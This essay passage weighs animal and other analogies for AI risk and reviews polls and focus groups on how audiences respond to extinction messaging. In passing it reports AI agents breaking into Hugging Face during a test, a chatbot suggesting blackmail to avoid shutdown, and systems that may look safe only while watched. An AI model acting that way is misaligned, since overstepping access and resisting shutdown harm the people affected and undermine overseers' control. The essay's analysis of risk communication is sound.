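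Barnett finds the same problem in Soares's comparison of AI training with evolution, which "trained" humans to leave descendants and produced people who use contraception. He asks why nobody compares training with what a person learns in one lifetime. He cites the researcher Quintin Pope, who argues that each person learns afresh from birth, so ancient and modern people are more like two systems that were trained differently than like one system that evolution trained in the ancient world and then released into the unfamiliar modern one.

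Barnett would prefer speakers to gather all the relevant cases and count how often each outcome occurred, but the result depends on what they count. Humans have domesticated only a few dozen of about 6,500 mammal species, so a commenter reasonably called the golden retriever a more selective example than the chimpanzee. Yet livestock outweigh wild mammals by more than ten to one, so by weight most non-human mammals are domesticated. Barnett replied that people don't breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers do select AIs for it. His reply is more useful than either count because it concerns how AIs get their traits.

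### Whether AIs would treat us as we treat animals

In an earlier comment that he expanded into the essay, Barnett called the idea that AIs could treat us as we treat animals one of two particularly bad comparisons, the other being with aliens. He argued that people will deliberately shape AIs to fill "human-shaped holes in our world". AIs learn from human writing and speak human languages, so they will probably share many of our concepts. People will inspect them and choose between them, and customers will want ones they can trust. Gorillas had no such influence on how humans developed. He concluded that the two situations have almost no relevant features in common.

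That conclusion goes too far. The gorilla comparison depends on a difference in power, and an AI that speaks fluent English could still be far more powerful than the people it speaks to. Barnett's points bear on whether it would want to harm them, which the gorilla comparison can't show. They make harm less likely, though one of them is doubtful. He wrote that engineers will determine AIs' behaviour directly, and a commenter who agreed with nearly everything else in his description said this was false and would stay false until researchers understood much better how the systems work inside. Agents that had learned from human writing and been selected by engineers still broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

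Barnett added another difference in the comments on *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (2025). Animals can't negotiate, sign contracts or take part in a legal system, and he thinks this largely explains why people exploit them. Since AIs and people can talk to each other, he would compare them with human groups of unequal power. Such groups have a long history of slavery and conquest, but large countries also trade with small ones without invading them, and large companies hire poor workers without enslaving them. He thinks institutions, such as property rights, matter more than kindness in determining which of these happens.

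Alistair Stewart replied that American slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, while most people protect newborn babies, who can't bargain at all. He thinks humans exploit animals because they benefit from it and have the power to do it. Barnett answered that communication makes peaceful trade possible but doesn't guarantee it. Stewart was still unpersuaded and said the hope of a good bargain sounded to him like a gorilla or an ant imagining how things would go with an approaching human.

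Barnett's comparison fits AI better than the gorilla analogy does because the two sides share language and institutions, but it understates the likely difference in power. Slaveholders needed workers and had to fear revolt, so even enslaved people had some means of resistance. Companies hire low-paid workers partly because nothing cheaper can do the work, but a superintelligence with robots might not need people at all.

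### The pushback on LessWrong

Barnett also suggested that people who worry about AI judge some comparisons more strictly than others. They readily criticize comparisons of AI to a toaster or to Google Maps. Cotra, for example, observed that engineers wrote Google Maps line by line, which is not how developers make modern AI. In the comments on LessWrong, an online forum where many people expect AI to be dangerous, Barnett said he gets "way more pushback" there for comparing AIs to domesticated animals than he thinks he would for comparing them to aliens. He finds this irrational, because domesticated animals are familiar and nobody has ever met an alien.

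One reply was that familiarity is the problem, because people who hear "dog" get a definite picture that may be wrong, while people who hear "alien" understand that nobody knows whether to expect something friendly, hostile or uninterested. Barnett doubted that "alien" leaves people so open-minded, since it makes him think of a Hollywood species that is bent on extermination and shares no history or culture with humans. Both views are guesses about what listeners think, and researchers could test them.

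The commenter who defended the alien comparison also suggested that people with limited time spend it criticizing bad arguments for conclusions they reject. If so, forum members' silence about the alien comparison doesn't mean they find it sound. Barnett admitted that he was relying on an unreliable memory, and nobody seems to have counted the replies. Even an accurate count would show only that the members are biased, and they could still be right that dogs are the worse comparison.

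Barnett is open to the same charge of selectivity. He called the Google Maps comparison unrepresentative of intelligent optimists, but Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known optimists, had compared AI to a toaster the year before.

### Whether anyone can do without analogies

Barnett wants people to argue from detailed claims about AI instead of relying on comparisons. Several readers replied that this is impossible. One asked how anybody could reason about something that doesn't exist yet without analogies. Another agreed with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that people can't have a single thought without them.

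In his account of the future, Barnett described AIs as "born directly into our society". A commenter objected that this makes readers think of children, who mostly grow up to be decent if their families spend time with them. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as deliberately evocative, not as an argument. David Manheim made a more serious objection. Barnett calls his picture a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends" but gives no explicit model for it, and Manheim described this as "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". In effect, Barnett is using today's chatbots as an analogy for a future superintelligence. They are a better analogy than gorillas in that they are AI, but they lack the power that makes superintelligence worrying.

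The readers are right that people always reason from something they know, but it need not be an animal. Russell's coffee-fetching robot is simplified and imaginary, but anyone can check how its incentives follow from its goal, and can change the goal or the risk of being switched off to see what happens. A gorilla comparison has no such parts to adjust. It seems sensible, as one commenter proposed, to rank analogies below both models and careful counts of similar cases, and to answer a bad analogy briefly with a rival one before discussing how well each fits. Another commenter thought no animal is a good or bad comparison in itself, because that depends on the point the speaker is making.

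### Dogs, chimpanzees, mothers, horses and corporations

The rival comparisons make very different assumptions. The table sets them beside the gorillas.

| Comparison | What stands for AI | Its goals | Its origin | Who has the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and gorillas | Humans | Their own, with some concern for gorillas | Evolution, with no say for gorillas | Humans |
| Dog and owner | The dog | Mostly friendly to people | People bred it from wolves | The owner |
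| Chimpanzee in a human home | The chimpanzee | A wild animal's, whatever its upbringing | Evolution, then human care | The keepers, until it is strong enough to hurt them |
| Mother and baby | The mother | The baby's welfare, among other things | Evolution | The mother, though the baby influences her |
| Horses after the car | The car | None | Engineers and companies | The people who own both |
| Corporation and public | The corporation | Profit, usually | Founders and the law | Shared between corporations and governments |
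| Unequal human groups | The stronger group | Much like the weaker group's | The same species | The stronger group, within its institutions |

Dogs and chimpanzees differ mainly in whether people bred them, and experiments suggest that breeding matters a great deal. In 2003 researchers in Budapest gave dogs and hand-raised wolves a task that they had secretly made impossible. The dogs soon looked to the person beside them, while the wolves mostly kept trying. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred farmed foxes, letting only the tamest reproduce. The share of cubs eager for human contact reached 18 percent after 10 generations and 35 percent after 20. This helps Barnett's case if training AI resembles breeding, since developers can go through many rounds of training in a day. But unlike a fox, a capable AI might know that someone is testing it.

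Even a perfectly bred dog is a poor analogy for a superintelligence, because its owner is in charge. American dogs kill several dozen people a year, fewer than one per million dogs, and people accept the risk because each bad dog can hurt only a few of them. Cotra's chimpanzee analogy has the same limitation. In 2009 a chimpanzee called Travis, who had lived with a Connecticut couple since infancy, attacked his owner's friend and destroyed much of her face. The police shot him that day. The case supports Cotra's warning that good behaviour in a young animal can mislead its keepers, but it isn't an example of people losing control to a stronger party.

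Geoffrey Hinton proposed a comparison in which the AI is stronger and people still do well. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that a mother and her baby are the only case we have of a more intelligent being under the control of a less intelligent one. He suggested that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, though he admitted that he didn't know how. A baby's control over its mother is limited. It can get her out of bed at night, but she decides where they live. Babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, and people in Hinton's future might not. Mothers usually care more for their own babies than for anyone else's, so the AI would have to regard people as its own, even though they made it.

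In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which had lost their jobs to machines. The comparison depends only on machines doing the work more cheaply, not on AI having goals or being very intelligent. The number of horses fell because their owners stopped breeding them, so the comparison is about what other people would do with workers they no longer needed. Unlike horses, workers can vote and own shares in the machines. The United States now has more than 6 million horses, about twice as many as in 1960, mostly because people enjoy riding them.

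Cotra also used corporations as a comparison, saying that a company is made of people but often pursues something that isn't a simple average of what those people want. Barnett disagreed in the 2025 discussion, writing that a company's pursuit of profit mostly reflects its shareholders' wish for money. Both can be partly right, since a shareholder may want clean rivers as well as money, and a company may be much better at supplying the money.

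The East India Company, a corporation, ruled much of India and had an army of some 200,000 in the early nineteenth century. Britain's government took over its territories in 1858, about a century after the company had conquered Bengal. People can therefore regain control of a powerful institution they created, but here it took a long time, left India under British rule, and required a government stronger than the company.

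In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett compared AIs with unusual abilities to genetically engineered people who are cleverer and more persuasive than everyone else. He expects most of these people to work within existing institutions, as he does with his revived Neanderthals. The example is reassuring partly because such people would still resemble us.

### How the comparison steers the remedy

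The choice of analogy can affect the law. In the 1990s American courts had to decide whether an online service was responsible for what its users wrote. In 1991 a federal court compared CompuServe to a library or bookstore, which can't read everything it carries, and found it not liable. In 1995 a New York court compared Prodigy to a newspaper, because Prodigy removed some messages, and held that it could be liable. The Prodigy ruling punished a company for trying to keep order, and Congress overturned it the following year.

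Matthijs Maas examined how this could happen with AI in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI. He argues that metaphors affect how engineers develop a technology, how academics study it, which problems regulators take up, how policymakers debate them, and how legislators and courts respond. He collected 55 comparisons and, according to Making Science Public's *ai metaphor studies an overview* (2025), sorted them into five groups by the aspect of AI they emphasize. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts, for example, "critical strategic asset" with "generally enabling technology". A government that sees AI as a strategic asset will want to keep it from rivals, while one that sees it as an enabling technology will want its industries to use it widely. Maas doesn't consider either comparison wrong, but he warns that a badly chosen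 one can lead to ineffective or even dangerous laws once people stop questioning it.

The comparison people choose also steers them towards particular remedies. Someone who thinks of gorillas will want to avoid creating a stronger species, or at least be able to switch it off. Someone who thinks of dogs will want good breeding and responsible owners. The car suggests sharing out the income from machines, the corporation suggests regulators and courts, and Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother suggests research into how to make an AI care. Each remedy could be useless against the danger in another comparison. A generous state income wouldn't protect people from an AI that would take their bodies apart for raw material, and an off switch wouldn't help a worker whose employer wanted to keep the machine running.

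A familiar case can suggest more than one remedy. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, President Johnson's advisers argued in 1965 about which past event Vietnam resembled. Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, was a reason to fight. Korea could support either side, because American troops had saved the South, but more than 36,000 of them had died in a war that ended in stalemate.

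### A test for readers

The advice from Barnett's critics that seems most useful is Chris Leong's. He suggested that writers pair an analogy with a plausible alternative and explain where AI falls between them. Readers can do this for themselves, in three steps:

1. Name the relation that the comparison relies on, in a sentence that doesn't mention the animal.
2. Look for a case among the same animals, or very similar ones, where the relation holds but the outcome is different.
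3. Try a rival comparison, and find the difference between the two that changes the conclusion.

Cotra's chimpanzee analogy rests on the idea that a creature's upbringing doesn't remove dangerous tendencies it was born with, and that these can appear when it becomes strong. Many chimpanzees raised by people never maul anybody, so the comparison supports a risk and not a certainty. The rival comparison is the golden retriever, which also grows up in a human home, but people chose its ancestors for their behaviour. Which animal is the better analogy for AI depends on whether training selects for systems that are safe or only for systems that look safe while someone is checking. Researchers can investigate that by testing systems when they don't appear to know that anyone is watching.

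The anthill analogy, by contrast, is about harm caused by indifference. The wood ant is a counter-example because the law protects it. The rival analogy is Hinton's mother, who, unlike the road builder, cares about the weaker party. Both the wood ant and the mother raise the question of how much an AI would care about people, but neither provides evidence about the answer.

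## How audiences respond to the comparisons

Speakers use the animal comparisons to explain the danger from AI or to persuade people that it is real. The most direct evidence of how well one of these comparisons persuades comes from four small polls of the American public, which Katja Grace and Nathan Young describe in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024). Grace and Young had helped write AI Impacts' catalogue of arguments, including the second species argument, and were curious whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to move other people. They call the polling "small and scrappy" and say they didn't check it carefully for errors.

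### Polling people on the second species argument

About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again. One of the eleven was a control. Like the others, it had a heading that labelled it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only an argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

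In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percent. Many people were already worried. The average estimate was 24 percent, although half gave 11 percent or less.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human affairs going out of control, for example because AI gives people catastrophically powerful tools or because events move too fast. Arguments about new agents with their own goals, including the second species argument, raised estimates less. This might suggest that people worry more about other people than about ending up in the gorillas' position.

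The poll is too small to show that. Dividing 500 people among eleven arguments gives each argument about 45 readers. If 20 percent of them move up and 15 percent move down, that is nine people against seven. Groups of 45 vary a lot by chance, and the standard error of the gap between the two shares is

√((0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05²) / 45) ≈ 0.088

or about four people. So an argument that was exactly as persuasive as the average could easily have shown five more people moving down than up, or ten more moving up than down. If all eleven arguments had been equally persuasive, the poll would still have produced a ranking, and something would have come top. Reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two arguments would take about 550 readers for each, or 6,000 people in all.

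Even the overall rise is uncertain. About 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to move in either direction, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in 15.

Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the arguments. Estimates changed more, in both directions, among people who used a slider than among people who typed a number, and Grace and Young think this is because it is hard to put a slider in the same place twice. People who answered with buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because two of the buttons were for less than 1 percent and for 1 to 5 percent. The question may also have confused people. One reader of the results said he couldn't have answered it, because many things he would call substantial disempowerment don't seem nearly as bad as extinction. This matters especially for the species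 argument, since gorillas are disempowered but not extinct.

The ratings are even harder to interpret than the estimates. The music argument ranked third from bottom at raising estimates, as a control should, but third from top for being compelling. Another reader suggested that people had rated it as an argument that AI will help to make music, which it supports well. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. Every argument averaged between 2 and 3, so a speaker will not learn much by asking an audience whether the gorilla comparison was compelling.

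### What counterarguments did

In an early round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. In later rounds, without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about once in 80 tries, so this result is firmer than the ranking. But the people who saw counterarguments and the people who didn't took part in different rounds, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

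AI Impacts lists counterarguments to the second species argument, including that elephants don't rule moths and that calculators are better than people at arithmetic but don't dominate anyone. Neither settles the question, but a person who reads a claim followed by several objections and no replies can reasonably end up less worried. A reader of the poll suggested adding a response to each counterargument to see whether that would cancel the effect. Until somebody tries this, the 20 and 15 percent figures apply to people who hear an argument alone, as they might in a short video. In a debate, people would probably also hear objections, such as that humans protect gorillas.

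A fall in the estimate also doesn't always mean that an argument failed. The argument from expert opinion, which gave 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts assign to human extinction, performed worst. Most participants probably started with a higher estimate, so the experts' figure gave them a good reason to lower it. The gorilla comparison contains no number, so people who hear it have to decide for themselves how much to change their estimate.

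### An orangutan with a stick

To illustrate the species argument, AI Impacts described an orangutan that uses a stick to control some juice while humans control the orangutan, and asked whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. A contributor to an online forum, who admired the project, thought the passage sounded as though aliens had written it, since hardly anyone speaks of controlling juice. The contributor suggested using the more familiar chimpanzee and saying more plainly that humans are weaker than chimpanzees but more intelligent, and can destroy their habitat or put them in zoos. The contributor would then ask whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

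One commenter preferred the original question, whether orangutans should have invented humans, saying it made him think directly of people now building something that could have power over them. A second replied that people unused to thought experiments might just call the question silly, since orangutans can't invent humans. A third thought those people would be essentially right, because orangutans did not invent humans and evolution has so little in common with how companies train AI that the comparison is no evidence at all.

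The question about inventing humans keeps the part of the comparison that best fits our situation, the decision to create a stronger party, but people have to imagine something that never happened. The question about whether chimps are better off is about something real, but it leaves out that decision, and people can answer it by pointing to wildlife parks. Carlsmith's advice that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans has the same strength and weakness as the orangutan version.

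One participant in the discussion, a drama teacher who also hosts trivia nights, guessed that ten of the hundred or so people he regularly deals with would understand the proposed explanations if they spent 20 seconds on them. This is one man's guess, but he spends more time in front of ordinary audiences than most people who write about superintelligence.

### Extinction as a reason to act

Larger studies have tested messages about extinction in general. Their results apply only indirectly to the animal comparisons, because a comparison can explain how people might die without making the audience want to act.

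*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least for taking action, such as signing a petition. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, which makes the ranking far more reliable than the one from the AI Impacts polls. Overall, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth.

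The method can only rank messages against each other. Some theme had to come last, and a person who found all six themes alarming would still have had to call one of the four messages on the screen the least compelling. The wording of a single message can also strongly affect a theme's result. A message about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt what was real did badly enough to lower the result for the whole mental health theme. People picked the theme's other messages as best and worst about equally often. The extinction theme's three messages can't represent every way of talking about extinction, so a message using the anthill analogy might do better or worse than the theme's average.

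Trippenbach and two of his colleagues' organizations want the public to press for AI regulation, and they conclude that campaigners should start with jobs and children. They suggest several reasons why warnings of extinction don't move people. Reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they pay less attention to things they can't connect with their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly on messages about AI. If the last explanation is right, an animal comparison might help, because an anthill is familiar and a superintelligence isn't. But people are used to being the more powerful side in that comparison. A homeowner who has poured boiling water on a nest may easily understand indifference and still struggle to imagine being in the ants' position.

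Believing in the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and didn't name AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Perhaps many of them say "likely" without quite meaning it, or mean it but can't think of anything to do. Either way, a better comparison that only convinced more people that extinction is likely would change little.

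People also readily agree with general statements about AI risk, but that doesn't mean they will vote on the issue. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities, 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. In another poll, 70 percent of voters agreed.

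### Real incidents and vivid stories

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In the first, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second, the firm replaced the warnings with a plain account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious says the account had a sizable persuasive effect, and that talk of future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering.

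The firm also rewrote other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people stupider, which users of AI didn't believe about themselves, with a claim that AI is dehumanizing. It also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, and focus groups are small, but the explanation Engagious prefers is plausible. The incident serves the same purpose as a gorilla comparison used to show that something is possible, and it works better because the audience doesn't have to reason from apes to machines. It shows less than some audiences may think, since agents that get past a barrier during a test are still far from taking control of the world.

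Participants in the second round also made their own comparisons, all from films and television. They mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Maximum Overdrive* (in which trucks and other machines start killing people) and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks its own reference to Hollywood may have prompted these comparisons. Films like these usually show machines that deliberately turn on people, an idea Hawking used the anthill analogy to correct.

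An experiment with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia tested whether vivid stories cause more concern than statistics. The researchers wrote short texts about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and an AI that designs chemical weapons, each in one version about a single victim and another giving the scale of the problem in numbers. Every text increased people's concern. The versions about one victim increased it slightly more, by 0.06 on the researchers' scale, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Participants found these versions more vivid, and the researchers attribute most of the difference in concern to that. The text that raised concern the most described one victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only invented case, and the others came from news reports.

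This result is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to tell stories about a future that hasn't happened. What it means for the comparisons is less clear, because the victims in the experiment were human, while those in the comparisons are animals, usually a whole colony or species. A speaker could describe one gorilla caught in a snare, but people might then care more about gorillas and no more about AI. One commenter on the experiment wrote that increased concern is useful to measure only if people have also come to understand something true, a caution that applies to every study here.

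### An evening at Harvard and a month of reading

The most carefully measured public event took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised objections he had collected beforehand, and took questions afterward. The audience answered the same survey before and after the event. Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people, about half of those who came, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

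The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose by about 6 percentage points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

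People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have found some of Kestin's objections more convincing, such as the argument that language models might understand human goals because they learn from human writing, but two people are too few to tell.

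Newcomers also became more confident in their answers after only an hour with one guest, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. A familiar image that makes an argument easy to follow may also make people feel that they have understood the whole subject. This is close to Barnett's complaint that analogies give people a model that hasn't been justified. The survey can't test this, because it measured the effect of the whole evening and didn't separate out the comparisons.

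The audience was also unusual. Its members had come to hear the co-author of a book with that title, and before he spoke 93 percent of them already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. No comparison group heard a different talk, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people who reported the results. Some people may also have felt that they ought to give a higher number after listening to him, though the survey was anonymous.

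Objections reversed the effect in the early AI Impacts round but not at Harvard. This may be because Soares was there to answer them, whereas Grace and Young's readers saw the objections without replies. The two audiences were so different that this is only a guess, but it fits the suggestion that replying to each counterargument might cancel its effect.

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an online test in which people read one of several essays about the risk from AI. About two-thirds of the increase in concern remained after a month. There was no firm evidence that one essay worked better than another, though the effect of one seemed to fade unusually fast, and some readers said that a different one repelled them. The blogger's own essay was somewhat underrepresented among the people whose concern rose the most.

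### Misunderstandings and successes that people report

Individual stories about the comparisons are easy to find, but they are anecdotes, usually told by the person who was doing the explaining.

In one of the clearest accounts of an audience's response, a man tried to explain the risk from AI to his father, starting with misaligned goals and the limits of current methods for correcting them. His father concluded that giving powerful tools to people with different values was risky but did not threaten humanity's existence. The son realized that his father was still picturing a bad person using a good tool, so he compared the AI to highway builders who flatten an ant nest because the ants don't matter to them, not because they hate them. The son wrote that his father found this clearer because it showed that people already treat some creatures with indifference and that an AI could do the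 same without any human or machine meaning harm.

The highway analogy worked here because it corrected a particular mistake the father had made, and because his son had already explained the rest of the argument. The son similarly thinks analogies work best when they support a precise idea, and that some of Yudkowsky's earlier explanations relied too much on metaphor and too little on logic. His father's view resembles the result of the AI Impacts polls, where arguments about human misuse did slightly better than arguments about independent agents. Misuse may be what many people think of first. One contributor to the forum discussion about the orangutan proposed going along with this view and telling people that AI will free dictators from having to keep their subordinates happy. He thought this would be easier to believe and would lead to the same policies. Perhaps it would, but people who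 feared only dictators would have no reason to object to a government they trusted having a superintelligence.

Another objection is that AI is not alive, which Andreessen made when he compared it to a toaster. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers to the extinction statement. According to its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 5 percent of those who disagreed mentioned that AI is not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough to cause harm, and 8.8 percent that it would be under human control. Both were among the less common themes. More people would probably have agreed with these objections if someone had suggested them, because the figures reflect only the objections people thought of unprompted. They are some evidence that only a few skeptics would raise the toaster objection, which some speakers prepare their animal comparison to answer.

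Professional communicators have found that blunt statements work too. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer, founded Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown tests on OpenAI's o3. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he describes practising his message on strangers in bars, airports and taxis. He says terms such as "recursive self-improvement" meant nothing to them, but they wanted to hear more when he told them "I think we might all die". He got their attention without an analogy, though he may have needed one to explain how that could happen.

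Seeking attention can also get in the way of an accurate explanation. The same article quotes Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI for the YouTube channel *Species*. Few people watched his video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Spartz then found a detail in the research paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. The word "murder" suggests a villain, which is the impression that speakers who use the anthill analogy are trying to remove. View counts also don't show belief. The science presenter Hank Green made a paid video about AI with ControlAI, a group that warns of extinction, and it drew 1.8 million views on his channel. Green says he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

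### A test that would isolate the image

None of these studies tested an animal analogy against the same claim in plain words. The AI Impacts polls came closest, but each of their arguments made a different claim. Even if the second species argument had been clearly more persuasive than the argument about fast change, the polls could not have shown whether the ape comparison or the claim about control was responsible.

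A better experiment would pair each comparison with a plain statement of its point. For the gorillas, the plain text would say that people could come to depend on the decisions of a more capable system; for the anthill, that a system could kill people as a side effect of something else; and for the Neanderthals, that machines could displace people by using the same resources better. An unrelated control would bring the total to seven texts of equal length, and a computer would assign each participant one at random. Each text should come in several wordings, because a single badly worded sentence can make a theme do poorly, as happened with mental health.

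Researchers should measure whether readers understand a comparison before measuring whether it persuades them. After people read the anthill analogy, researchers could ask them whether the AI in the argument wants to hurt anyone, and whether it would leave people alone if they moved out of its way. After the gorilla analogy, they could ask whether the argument implies that people will die out. Many readers will probably say yes, which is more than Russell or Bostrom claims. After the Neanderthal analogy, they could ask whether the machines would have to attack. They could also ask whether the text was insulting, because some people may dislike being compared to ants so much that they stop listening.

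Measuring understanding would also be cheap. If 40 percent of people answered correctly after the plain text and 55 percent after the analogy, a study with 170 readers of each text would detect the difference about four times in five. Changes in belief are harder to measure. With 550 readers for each of the seven texts, a study would need nearly 4,000 people and could detect only differences of 10 points or more. Participants should type their estimates, because a slider adds noise. A reader of the AI Impacts polls who knew the psychology of reasoning suggested a scale from 0 to 10 instead of a probability. He noted that when people are told a group is 70 percent engineers and 30 percent lawyers, they sometimes say the odds of picking an engineer at random are fifty-fifty.

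Half the participants would then read an objection, such as that humans protect gorillas or that engineers can switch a machine off, and half of those would also read a reply. This would show whether objections weaken the comparisons less than they weaken plain statements. A month later the researchers would ask everyone again, without warning, what they remembered and what they now thought. The comparisons may have their largest advantage then, because most people will probably remember an anthill longer than a sentence about side effects.

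More than one possible result would go against the speakers who use the images. If the anthill comparison raised people's estimates of the danger, but left them no more likely than readers of the plain text to say that the machine meant no harm, it would be frightening people without explaining anything. A speaker who wanted to be understood would then do better with the plain text. If people instead understood the mechanism better but didn't think it any more likely, the comparison would have done all that an explanation can be expected to do.
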